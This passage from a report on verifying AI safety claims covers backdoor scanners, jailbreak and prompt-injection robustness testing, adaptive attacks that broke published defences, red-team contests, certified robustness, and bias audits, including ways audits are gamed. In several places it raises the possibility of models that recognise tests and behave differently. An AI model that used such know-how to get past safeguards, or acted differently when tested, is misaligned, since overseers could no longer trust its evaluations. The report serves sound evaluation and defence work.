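Only about 4.5% of the scanner's alarms (95 of 2,093) are correct, because clean models are so much more common that the 2% that are falsely flagged far outnumber the backdoored ones. If one model in 20 had a backdoor, as might be true of files from a suspicious account, about 71% of alarms would be correct.

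If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged the model, and its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's, the probability of a backdoor would rise from 4.5% to about 69%. The mistakes may not be independent, because TrojAI found that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors, and these could fool both scanners.

If a model passes the scan, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. This assumes that the scanner's 95% detection rate applies to the attacker's method. If the scanner catches 30% of backdoors of that type, the chance falls only to about one in 1,400.

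### What a gate should do with the result

An alarm should put the model on hold. If the scanner has reconstructed a trigger, testers can try it in an isolated environment, with the tools and settings the model will have in use. If the trigger reliably causes harmful behaviour, the model should fail the gate, whether somebody planted the trigger or the model learned it by accident. The developer should then trace the trigger's source and check other models that share it.

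If testers can't reproduce any harm, they should try a different kind of test, such as comparing the model's weights with its parent's. The decision then depends on how much it would cost to reject a clean model. At the earlier example's threshold of 1%, a 4.5% chance of a backdoor is enough to reject a downloaded model that is easy to replace. A developer has reason to investigate longer before discarding a model from its own $80 million training run.

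A model with a clean scan can move to the next check, but the developer should keep every other control in place, including limits on the tools and credentials the model can use and monitoring after release. The record should name the scanner and its version, the types of trigger it can find, and the largest model anyone has tested it on.

Reviewers can also measure the scanner's accuracy instead of relying on published figures. An independent team plants a backdoor of a stated type in each of 59 copies of the model and mixes them with clean copies. If the scanner finds all 59, reviewers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of backdoors of that type. Planting the 59 backdoors would cost about $1,800 at the roughly $30 that Mada spent on a typical training run, but far more for a frontier model. To be equally confident that the false alarm rate is below 2%, reviewers would need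 the scanner to check 149 clean models without raising an alarm.

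## Verifying adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving correctly on inputs that an attacker designs after the model is trained. Any model can fail on such inputs, even if nobody has planted a backdoor in it. The usual attacks on language models are prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users get a model to help with something its developer has forbidden.

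### What a robustness claim has to state

Reviewers can check a claim of robustness only if it states four things:

- the attacker's goal and skill
- the attacker's access to the model
- the attacker's budget in attempts, hours or money
- the outcome that counts as a failure

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each change to the input affects the output. At the middle level the attacker sees the model's scores for each possible output, and at the lowest level only the final text. Knowing the defence also helps the attacker. Attacks on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% when the attacker knew its design and code. If a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone has white-box access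 and can also retrain the model, so tests through a chat window no longer support a claim that the model is robust.

The attacker's skill can change the result even more. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models with attacks built from 67 known components. Of these attacks, 1,000 were random combinations and 500 were put together by experts. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6.3%) and 385 of the expert ones (77%) were universal jailbreaks. Its developer could truthfully report that the model resisted 94% of attacks or 23%, depending on which set it used.

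The number of attempts an attacker can make has a similar effect. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra will succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

The definition of failure also needs care. Under the 75% mark, an attack that works 40% of the time does not count as a failure, although an attacker could send each request three times and get an answer to about 78% of them. Failures also differ in severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a scale that accounts for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

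A robustness score alone isn't enough to decide whether a model passes a gate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method as well as the model, so a tester can change the rate by changing any of these and leaving the model as it is.

### Guarantees from random noise

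For some systems, mathematics can replace testing. Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same under small changes to the input. It works as follows:

1. Software makes many copies of the input, for example a photograph, and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.
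3. The software estimates p_A, the probability of the most common label, and p_B, the probability of the runner-up.
4. It calculates the radius *R* within which no change to the input can alter the answer:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, and the radius is:

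R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The guarantee holds because a small change to the photograph moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much.

The radius limits the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing a single value from 0 to 1 has size 1, so the guarantee covers it. A typical input for image classifiers has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 1.16 allows each to change by less than 1/255. A sticker on a road sign would usually change the image by more than the radius allows.

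The software can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee is probabilistic. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p_A is above 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 at the same σ. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the computing and raises the radius only to about 1.91. More noise would also enlarge the radius, but it makes the picture harder to classify.

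*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight version of the guarantee. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, its classifier was correct and certified against changes smaller than 0.5 for 49% of images. A certificate shows only that an answer is stable, so the answer may still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same certification procedure to measure the size of the region around a malicious input that gets the wrong label.

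### Exact verifiers

Other tools prove properties of the network itself. They start from a range of allowed inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each neuron can reach. If the worst possible output is acceptable, the tool has proved the property.

These bounds are often too loose. Suppose *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, one neuron computes max(0, *a* − *b*), and another computes max(0, *b* − *a*). Each can reach 1, so simple bounds put the maximum of their sum at 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never both positive. A verifier finds this by splitting the problem into two cases, *a* ≥ *b* and *a* < *b*, and bounding each one. Each further split can double the number of cases, so exact proofs for large networks require a lot of computation.

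Researchers compare these tools every year at the VNN-COMP competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, came first among seven tools, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong verdict. The heavy penalty suits a stage gate, where a false proof could let a model pass wrongly. One set of problems contained only false properties with hard-to-find counterexamples, so any tool that "proved" one probably had a bug.

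| Problem set | Network | What the tool had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs each | Ten safety properties of the turning advice |
| ViT | Two image transformers of two or three layers, about 60% accurate | The label survives a change of one step in 255 to every colour value |
| VGGNet16 | An image classifier with 138 million parameters | The label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 values |
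| safeNLP | Two text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |

Exact verification can realistically serve as evidence for ACAS Xu because the network is small and engineers can write down what it should do. The original verification took seconds to days per property, and some attempts never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples is about 2,900 times the size of VGGNet16, the competition's largest network.

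Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. Both kinds of guarantee need a measure of distance that separates harmless changes from harmful ones. In text, changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a complete rewrite can preserve it. A jailbreak also doesn't have to resemble any approved prompt. Nobody has a formula for "dangerous answer" that a verifier could apply to every possible output.

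The safeNLP problems avoid this by converting sentences into lists of 30 numbers before verification. The proof covers the small classifier that takes those numbers as input, but not the much larger model that produces them. An unusual paraphrase may also fall outside the verified box. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems. That would give a gate one certified component, but the larger system behind the filter would still need testing.

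### Fixed attack suites

The cheapest test runs a fixed list of attacks and counts how many succeed. It is easy to repeat and gives a fair comparison between models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with one of the company's own. The index also measures whether models still answer harmless requests, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything.

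Timm and colleagues' study is a more demanding version, with components that allow more than 100 million combinations, so the team had to sample. Random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $278 each. Neither random search nor the experts found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one would cost at least $14,000. Developers have since released newer models, but the more than hundredfold difference in cost shows that a fixed suite can distinguish weak safeguards from stronger ones.

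Failing the minimum standard set by Timm and colleagues proves that a model's security is weak, but passing it doesn't prove that the security is strong. Developers often block the exact wording of well-known attacks, so a model may pass a public suite and fail on a small variation. Timm and colleagues also left out every attack that learns from the target's responses. Even $14,000 is a small obstacle for a criminal group with a serious plan.

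### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker studies the defence, tries an input and uses the result to improve the next attempt. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked 12 published defences this way in October 2025. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. With fixed attacks from a standard test, the rates were as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%.

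| Type of defence | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% for both |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for both |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% for all three |
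| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The conditions favoured the attacker. In the automated attacks on filters, the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a product can hide from its customers. Nasr and colleagues also assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of chips could break it in a day. The results show that a near-zero failure rate against old attacks is almost no evidence that a defence will stop new ones, but they do not give a failure rate for a complete commercial system, which combines several defences with account monitoring.

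### Red teams, contests and bounties

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. People are still better at it than programs in some settings. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who collectively broke every defence on a selected set of problems, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) summarises the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 findings on the safeguards of leading commercial systems. Every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, and protection varied between companies. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's red-teaming,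 Davies reports an increase from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months for some models. More capable models were hardly any safer, since capability test scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering effort.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It is one of the adaptive attacks that Timm and colleagues excluded. A program may therefore be able to jailbreak a system in less than the seven hours it once took experts, and reviewers should treat any measured time as an estimate based on the attack methods available at that date.

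Contests bring in more people than a developer can hire. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for breaking models from leading companies. According to Gray Swan's published contest figures, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke a model. A small team of testers picked without regard to skill could easily include nobody able to break one.

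A bug bounty, usually offered after release, pays outsiders who report a flaw. It can reveal attacks that the developer missed, but an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety because the developer rarely knows how many people tried, or whether someone succeeded and kept the method secret. Contest organisers can find out how many people tried by logging every attempt. For flaws found later, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre explore in *From bugs to bypasses* how to adapt the procedures for reporting software vulnerabilities.

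### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, the probability of that result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean attempts, the bound is about 1%. That sounds low, but an attacker who has 1,000 independent tries at a 1% rate will succeed at least once with near certainty:

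1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

To keep that attacker's chance of any success below 5%, the success rate per attempt has to be under about one in 19,500, and testers would need about 58,400 attempts without a success to show this. For other numbers of attacks, the test still needs about 58 attempts, all unsuccessful, for each one expected from the attacker. Limiting the attacker's attempts can take less work than enlarging the test. If the developer blocks an account after 20 suspicious requests, the attacker's chance of any success at a 1% rate per attempt falls to 18% per account, but this helps only if new accounts are hard to get.

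The attempts must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one idea may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide much less evidence of robustness than 300 independent attempts would.

The bound covers only attacks of the kind the testers sampled. The 2% and 96% measured for MetaSecAlign were both fair, but for different sets of attacks. More attempts from the first set would have made the 2% more precise but no closer to 96%. For the same reason, ordinary prompts are useless for finding backdoors. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as it did in the test, which may not be true of a model that recognises tests.

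Kaur measures how much a clean result should change a reviewer's mind. Take a reviewer who thinks it equally likely that a model's harm rate is *p* or half of *p*. After 520 clean prompts, the odds on the higher rate are multiplied by:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]⁵²⁰

If *p* is 1%, the factor is 0.07, and the reviewer's belief in the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If *p* is one in 1,000, the factor is 0.77, and the belief falls only to about 43%. At rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds. Kaur audited eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

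Better testers help more than longer lists of test prompts. If a red team breaks 90% of weak models but only 10% of strong ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is weak to a ninth of their previous value. At a harm rate of one in 1,000, getting as much evidence from passive prompts would take about 4,400 of them. If a team breaks every model it tests, its successes don't help reviewers tell weak models from strong ones.

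A gate can include a partial test of the red team, in which the team attacks a copy of the model with one safeguard switched off. If the team can't break this weakened copy, its failure to break the real model is weak evidence that the model is robust. A complete test is harder because it would also need a frontier model known to be robust for comparison, and nobody has one.

### Checking the test itself

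An outsider given a claim such as "no successful attacks in 300 attempts" should ask for the raw logs. A useful log records every attempt, including abandoned ones, because a developer could otherwise run 600 attempts and report only 300 that failed. Each entry includes the input, the full output, the verdict, the time and the exact version of the model and its filters.

The outsider can use the logs to regrade a sample by hand. Nasr and colleagues manually checked all their successful attacks, because the models that usually grade answers make mistakes and attackers can fool them too. If the grader misses 20% of harmful answers, 300 answers graded harmless support an upper bound of about 1.25% on the rate of harmful answers, instead of 1%.

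A second team can then rerun the test, though it should expect somewhat different results because language models give varying answers. If the first team got 63 successes in 1,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 5% to 8%. If the rerun got only 20 successes in the same number of attempts, the difference would be hard to explain by chance and might mean that somebody changed the model in between. Repeating the same attacks only checks the original measurement, so the second team would need to try new attacks to test whether the result extends beyond them.

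Some attacks should therefore stay secret from the developer. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, and it presents models to its contestants anonymously. A developer can read any attack that testers send through its ordinary service, so using an attack can reveal it. Testers can work on a copy of the model that doesn't send data back to the developer, or they can retire each set of attacks after one round and give it to the developer to help fix the model.

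Test results also go out of date. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The update eliminated all ten biological jailbreaks that experts had found, but the newer model had at least as many jailbreaks as the older one in each of the other four areas. A gate should require a retest after any change to the weights, filters, standing instructions or tools, and whenever somebody publishes a new kind of attack. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, similarly recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the same weights may have different safeguards on different platforms.

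### A weak criterion and a strong one

Published policies tend to describe robustness in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's requirement that red-teaming show attackers with realistic access and resources are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous help. The requirement does mention access and resources, but it doesn't quantify "highly unlikely" or "consistently." The assessors gave the policy 10% for numerical safeguard thresholds because it had none.

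The table compares a weaker criterion, "Red-teaming shows that the model is robust to jailbreaks", with a draft criterion that reviewers could apply to biological misuse. The draft's numbers are starting points.

| Part of the claim | Weak criterion | Strong criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Unstated | Ten outside testers who have each broken a comparable model |
| Access | Unstated | The release version through its normal interface, with a full description of the safeguards |
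| Budget | Unstated | 40 hours per tester and $20,000 of computing |
| Failure | "Jailbreak", undefined | One method gets usable answers to more than 10 of 100 dangerous questions that the developer hasn't seen |
| Pass mark | "Robust", undefined | No such method, and no success in 3,000 independent automated attempts |
| Check on the testers | None | They first break a copy with one safeguard switched off |
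| Harmless requests | None | The model refuses no more than 20 of 1,000 ordinary biology questions |
| Evidence | A summary | Complete logs, and a second team's rerun |
| Expiry | None | Any change to the model or its safeguards, or six months |

A model whose safeguards fail after seven hours of testing could pass the weak criterion if the testers stopped after five, but it would probably fail the strong one, which allows 400 hours. The 3,000 automated attempts bound the success rate of that type of attack at 0.1%, while the human testers look for methods outside the sample. At $100 an hour, the testers and their computing would cost about $60,000, less than 0.1% of the $80 million training run in the earlier example. A determined group that spends longer could still get past the safeguards, so a pass applies only to the attacker described in the table.

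The strong criterion may also stop nearly every model. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a way past every system it had tested, usually in far less than 400 hours. When a model fails, reviewers can hold the release, limit the model to vetted users, or let the developer make a smaller claim, such as resistance to one skilled person for ten hours. If they approve the smaller claim, they should record that they expect a better-funded attacker to succeed, and which other controls are supposed to limit the damage.

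## Verifying bias checks

A model that withstands every attack can still treat some groups of people worse than others. A claim that a model is unbiased is incomplete until the developer states which groups it compared, on what data and by which measure. The choice of measure matters most, because the same model can be biased by one reasonable-sounding measure and unbiased by another.

### Measures from one table

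Suppose a lender refuses loans to applicants who a model predicts will default. The table gives invented results for 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused | 400 | 160 |
| Would default, approved | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay, refused | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay, approved | 400 | 760 |

A "positive" here is a prediction of default, so a false positive is a reliable borrower whom the lender turns away. Four common measures come straight from the table:

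| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B | Harm if the groups differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Approved ÷ all applicants | 50% | 80% | One group gets fewer loans, for whatever reason |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Refused ÷ all who would repay | 20% | 5% | Reliable borrowers in one group lose loans more often |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Approved ÷ all who would default | 20% | 20% | More people in one group take on debts they can't repay |
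| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Would default ÷ all refused | 80% | 80% | A refusal is better justified in one group than in the other |

The model treats the groups equally on the last two measures, but not on the false positive rate, since a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused. The ratio of the selection rates is 50/80, or 0.63.

Calibration is similar to PPV but stricter, and it applies to scores. If the model gives people a 30% risk of default, about 30% of them should default in each group. Equal PPV doesn't guarantee this. In the example, 20% of the approved applicants in group A would default, but only 5% of those in group B. If a lender uses a badly calibrated score to set interest rates, one group pays a higher rate than its risk justifies.

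Error rates are hard to measure because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It needs records from a time when it approved everyone, or it has to approve a small random sample regardless of what the model predicts. Selection rates are convenient for regulators because they don't require this information, but they don't show whether a refusal was mistaken.

### Why the measures conflict

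Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group that would default. Among *N* applicants, *pN* would default, and the model catches (1 − FNR)*pN* of them. For each correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken refusals by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would repay gives:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Both groups have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, but their base rates are 50% and 20%:

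- Group A: (0.5/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 20%
- Group B: (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 5%

The lender can't fix this by building the model more carefully. As long as the base rates differ and the model makes some mistaken refusals, at least one of the three measures has to differ too.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) used this reasoning to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had cited the tool's unequal error rates as evidence of racial bias. Chouldechova showed that such differences follow when a tool has equal PPV across groups that reoffend at different rates. The 2017 version of the paper gives reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, if PPV and FNR were equal, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times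 as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

This explains the gap, but the gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova also showed that when people with high scores receive stricter penalties, unequal error rates can lead to disparate impact, an unintended and disproportionate harm to one group. The same scores would do less harm if a court used them to offer help. Reviewers therefore need to know what the model is for before they can choose a measure.

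The formula also affects whether the criterion should limit the gap or the ratio between the two false positive rates. With equal PPV and FNR, the ratio depends only on the base rates. If the lender improved the model to a PPV of 95% and an FNR of 5%, the false positive rates would fall to 5% and 1.25%. The ratio would still be four to one, but the gap would have shrunk from 15 percentage points to 3.75. The lender can therefore meet a limit on the gap more easily by making the model more accurate, but can't meet a limit on the ratio without giving up equal PPV or equal FNR.

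The lender could equalise the false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each group. A refusal would then be better justified in one group than in the other, and treating applicants differently by group may be illegal. A gate should include one main measure, an explanation of which harm makes it the right one, and results for the other measures, so that reviewers can see the trade-offs.

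### What a small sample can show

The best-known threshold for selection rates is the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, discussed in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The agency that enforces employment discrimination law has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Its federal backing has also become less certain. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination.

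Suppose an employer's tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. The ratio is exactly 0.80. To find the 95% confidence interval, an auditor works with the logarithm of the ratio:

ln(0.80) ± 1.96 × √(0.70/30 + 0.76/24)

Each fraction under the root is the share of a group that the tool rejected, divided by the number it selected from that group. Converted back, the interval runs from about 0.51 to 1.27. The tool might select women at about half the rate of men, or it might favour them, so this sample is not enough to tell whether the tool passes the rule.

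Samples this small often give wrong results, in either direction. If a tool selects 30% of both groups in the long run, one group's selection rate will still fall below four-fifths of the other's in about 30% of tests on 100 people from each group. If the true ratio between the rates is 0.70, the measured ratio will reach 0.80 by chance about as often.

Showing that a tool meets the rule takes far more data. If it selects 30% of men and 27% of women, the ratio is 0.90, and the lower end of the interval is above 0.80 only if each group has at least about 1,400 people. If the smaller group makes up 2% of applicants and everyone else belongs to the comparison group, the auditor needs about 38,000 applicants in total.

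A gate can pass a tool when the whole interval is above the threshold and block it when the whole interval is below. Otherwise the tool stays on hold while the auditor collects more data. The plan should fix the sample size in advance, because a developer who keeps adding data and checking the ratio can stop when the ratio looks good by chance.

### Checks on the data before training

Reviewers can check for three sources of bias before the training run: poor coverage, misleading labels and proxies for protected traits. Unlike poisoning, these can arise without an attacker. The checks work better on a fine-tuning set or the training data for a purpose-built classifier than on a web crawl, which rarely records who wrote a document.

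To check coverage, reviewers count the examples for each combination of group and outcome, not just for each group. A set of 10,000 past loans may include 200 from a small group. If a fifth of those borrowers defaulted, the model has only 40 examples of default in that group to learn from.

Labels often record something other than what the developer wants to predict. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its data shows who was arrested. If police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will look more dangerous than they are. The measures in the table can't reveal this because they are calculated as if the labels were correct, so a model can have equal error rates across groups and still reproduce the pattern of policing. Reviewers can ask people to relabel a random sample without seeing which group each example belongs to, then compare how often the new labels disagree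 with the old ones in each group. For arrests, they would need a second source, such as victim surveys, because people can't tell from an arrest record who committed a crime.

A proxy is a permitted field that carries information about a protected trait, for example a postcode that largely reveals a person's ethnicity. Deleting the ethnicity column does little if the proxies remain. One test is to train a small classifier to guess the trait from the other fields. A high AUC shows that those fields reveal the trait, but not that the finished model will use that information. Removing every proxy may discard useful fields such as income. The test's result is best treated as a list of things to test once the model exists.

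### Language models and hiring

Many bias benchmarks for language models test for stereotypes, for instance by having the model complete a sentence or choose between two people. A developer can run them on every checkpoint with little compute. Recent research on hiring gives reason to doubt that a model with a good score will make fair decisions.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) examined the hiring decisions of 29 language models, which favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Compared with human employers in decades of experiments using fictitious job applications, the models reversed racial discrimination, amplified a slight advantage for women, and reduced but did not eliminate the penalty for disability. These models could score well on a benchmark that tests only for hostile stereotypes about women or Black people, even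 though their decisions still depended on race and sex.

The wording of the task can also change the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the language of job advertisements in tests of six open-weight models. When the models played a recruiter, advertisements in "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as ambition, lowered the scores they gave female candidates. The effect size was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and communal language partly reversed the effect. Coded signals of exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates much more, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76. When the models played job seekers, the same signals made non-White personas less likely to express interest. A test with one neutral advertisement would have missed most of these effects.

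These results seem to conflict with the study of 29 models, which found an advantage for Black candidates. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both can be right. If both are, a bias score describes a model together with its prompt and may not hold for an employer who writes a different advertisement.

Equal decisions across demographic groups can hide differences inside a model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction in the models' activations that tracks perceived expertise. Shifting the activations along this direction changed hiring rates. These internal signals differed between groups even where the decisions showed no direct gap. Such a difference might affect decisions under another prompt, or it might never matter, so it justifies more testing but not failing the model.

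Testing one model at a time can also miss harm across employers. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in language models lead to some groups being excluded from hiring altogether more often than others. If ten employers each reject half of all applicants independently, all ten reject about one applicant in 1,000. If their models make identical decisions, all ten reject the same half. Each model could have the same selection rates in both cases.

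The evidence against benchmarks is indirect. A direct test would compare how many models rank by benchmark score with how they rank by hiring gap. Until someone shows that the rankings agree for a given task, a gate should require testing the model on that task.

A paired test is an efficient way to do this. The tester submits each of 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the name. Suppose the decision changes in 40 pairs, and 28 of the changes favour the male name. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The overall gap in selection rates is only 1.6 percentage points. A comparison of two separate groups of 1,000 would probably miss it, because the margin of error is about four points at a selection rate of 30%. The test should use the employer's own instructions and a range of real job advertisements. It detects the effect of the name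 but not of proxies elsewhere in the CV, so the auditor still needs selection rates for real applicants.

### How to game an audit

The easiest way to pass a bias audit is to choose the data it uses. Gerchick and colleagues discuss "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select data or models that produce better numbers to give a misleading picture. Small samples make this easy. If a tool with a true ratio of 0.70 reaches 0.80 by chance in about 30% of tests, a company that runs five tests and publishes the best result will appear to comply about 82% of the time.

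The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the full log of real applications, following a plan written beforehand, and report every test. The company still controls the log, but the auditor can compare the number of applications in it with an independent count, such as the number of confirmation emails sent to applicants.

A company can also show the auditor a different model from the one it uses. Before the audit, it should commit to a hash of the weights, the instructions and the cut-off score, because changing the cut-off alone can change the selection rates. Afterwards the auditor can send some of the same cases through the ordinary application page and compare the decisions. If a substitute model would decide 5% of cases differently, 59 cases give a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If a language model gives varying answers to the same case, the auditor has to compare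 rates over repeated runs instead. The test applications must also look genuine, in case the system can recognise a test.

Zero-knowledge proofs can verify a fairness calculation without revealing the model. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) does this for fully connected networks, a simple type in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

*FairZK* (2025) calculates a bound on unfairness without a test dataset, using the model's parameters and some aggregate information about the inputs. The calculation uses quantities such as the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. Proving the bound took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples is about 8,500 times as large. If the time grew in proportion, one proof would take about 34 days.

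A proof that uses no dataset prevents anyone from picking a favourable one, but somebody still has to supply honest aggregates. The bound can also be too loose to certify a fair model. The proof covers the model that the company committed to, so the gate still has to check that the same model is used on applicants. At present these proofs are practical for a credit or hiring classifier that produces a single score, and only if the bound matches the measure that the gate has chosen. For a language model that writes free text, reviewers would first have to agree on what to measure.

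### Local Law 144

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, so it is a useful test of what happens when an audit becomes compulsory. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

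The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't require auditors to examine disability, for which the study of 29 language models found a penalty.

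For tools that give scores, the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median, but employers may use a much higher cut-off. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the ratio falls to 0.70, which breaks the rule.

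Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The small number of audits doesn't prove widespread violations, because the law lets employers decide whether their tool counts. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

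In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. None of the low ratios came from comparing the sexes alone. The data behind the ratios was often weak:

- Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data instead of records from real use. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another report's data gave every group the same selection rate.
- Employers may pool their records, so a company can rely on an audit that contains none of its own applicants.
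- Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless ratios but leaves those groups without any check.
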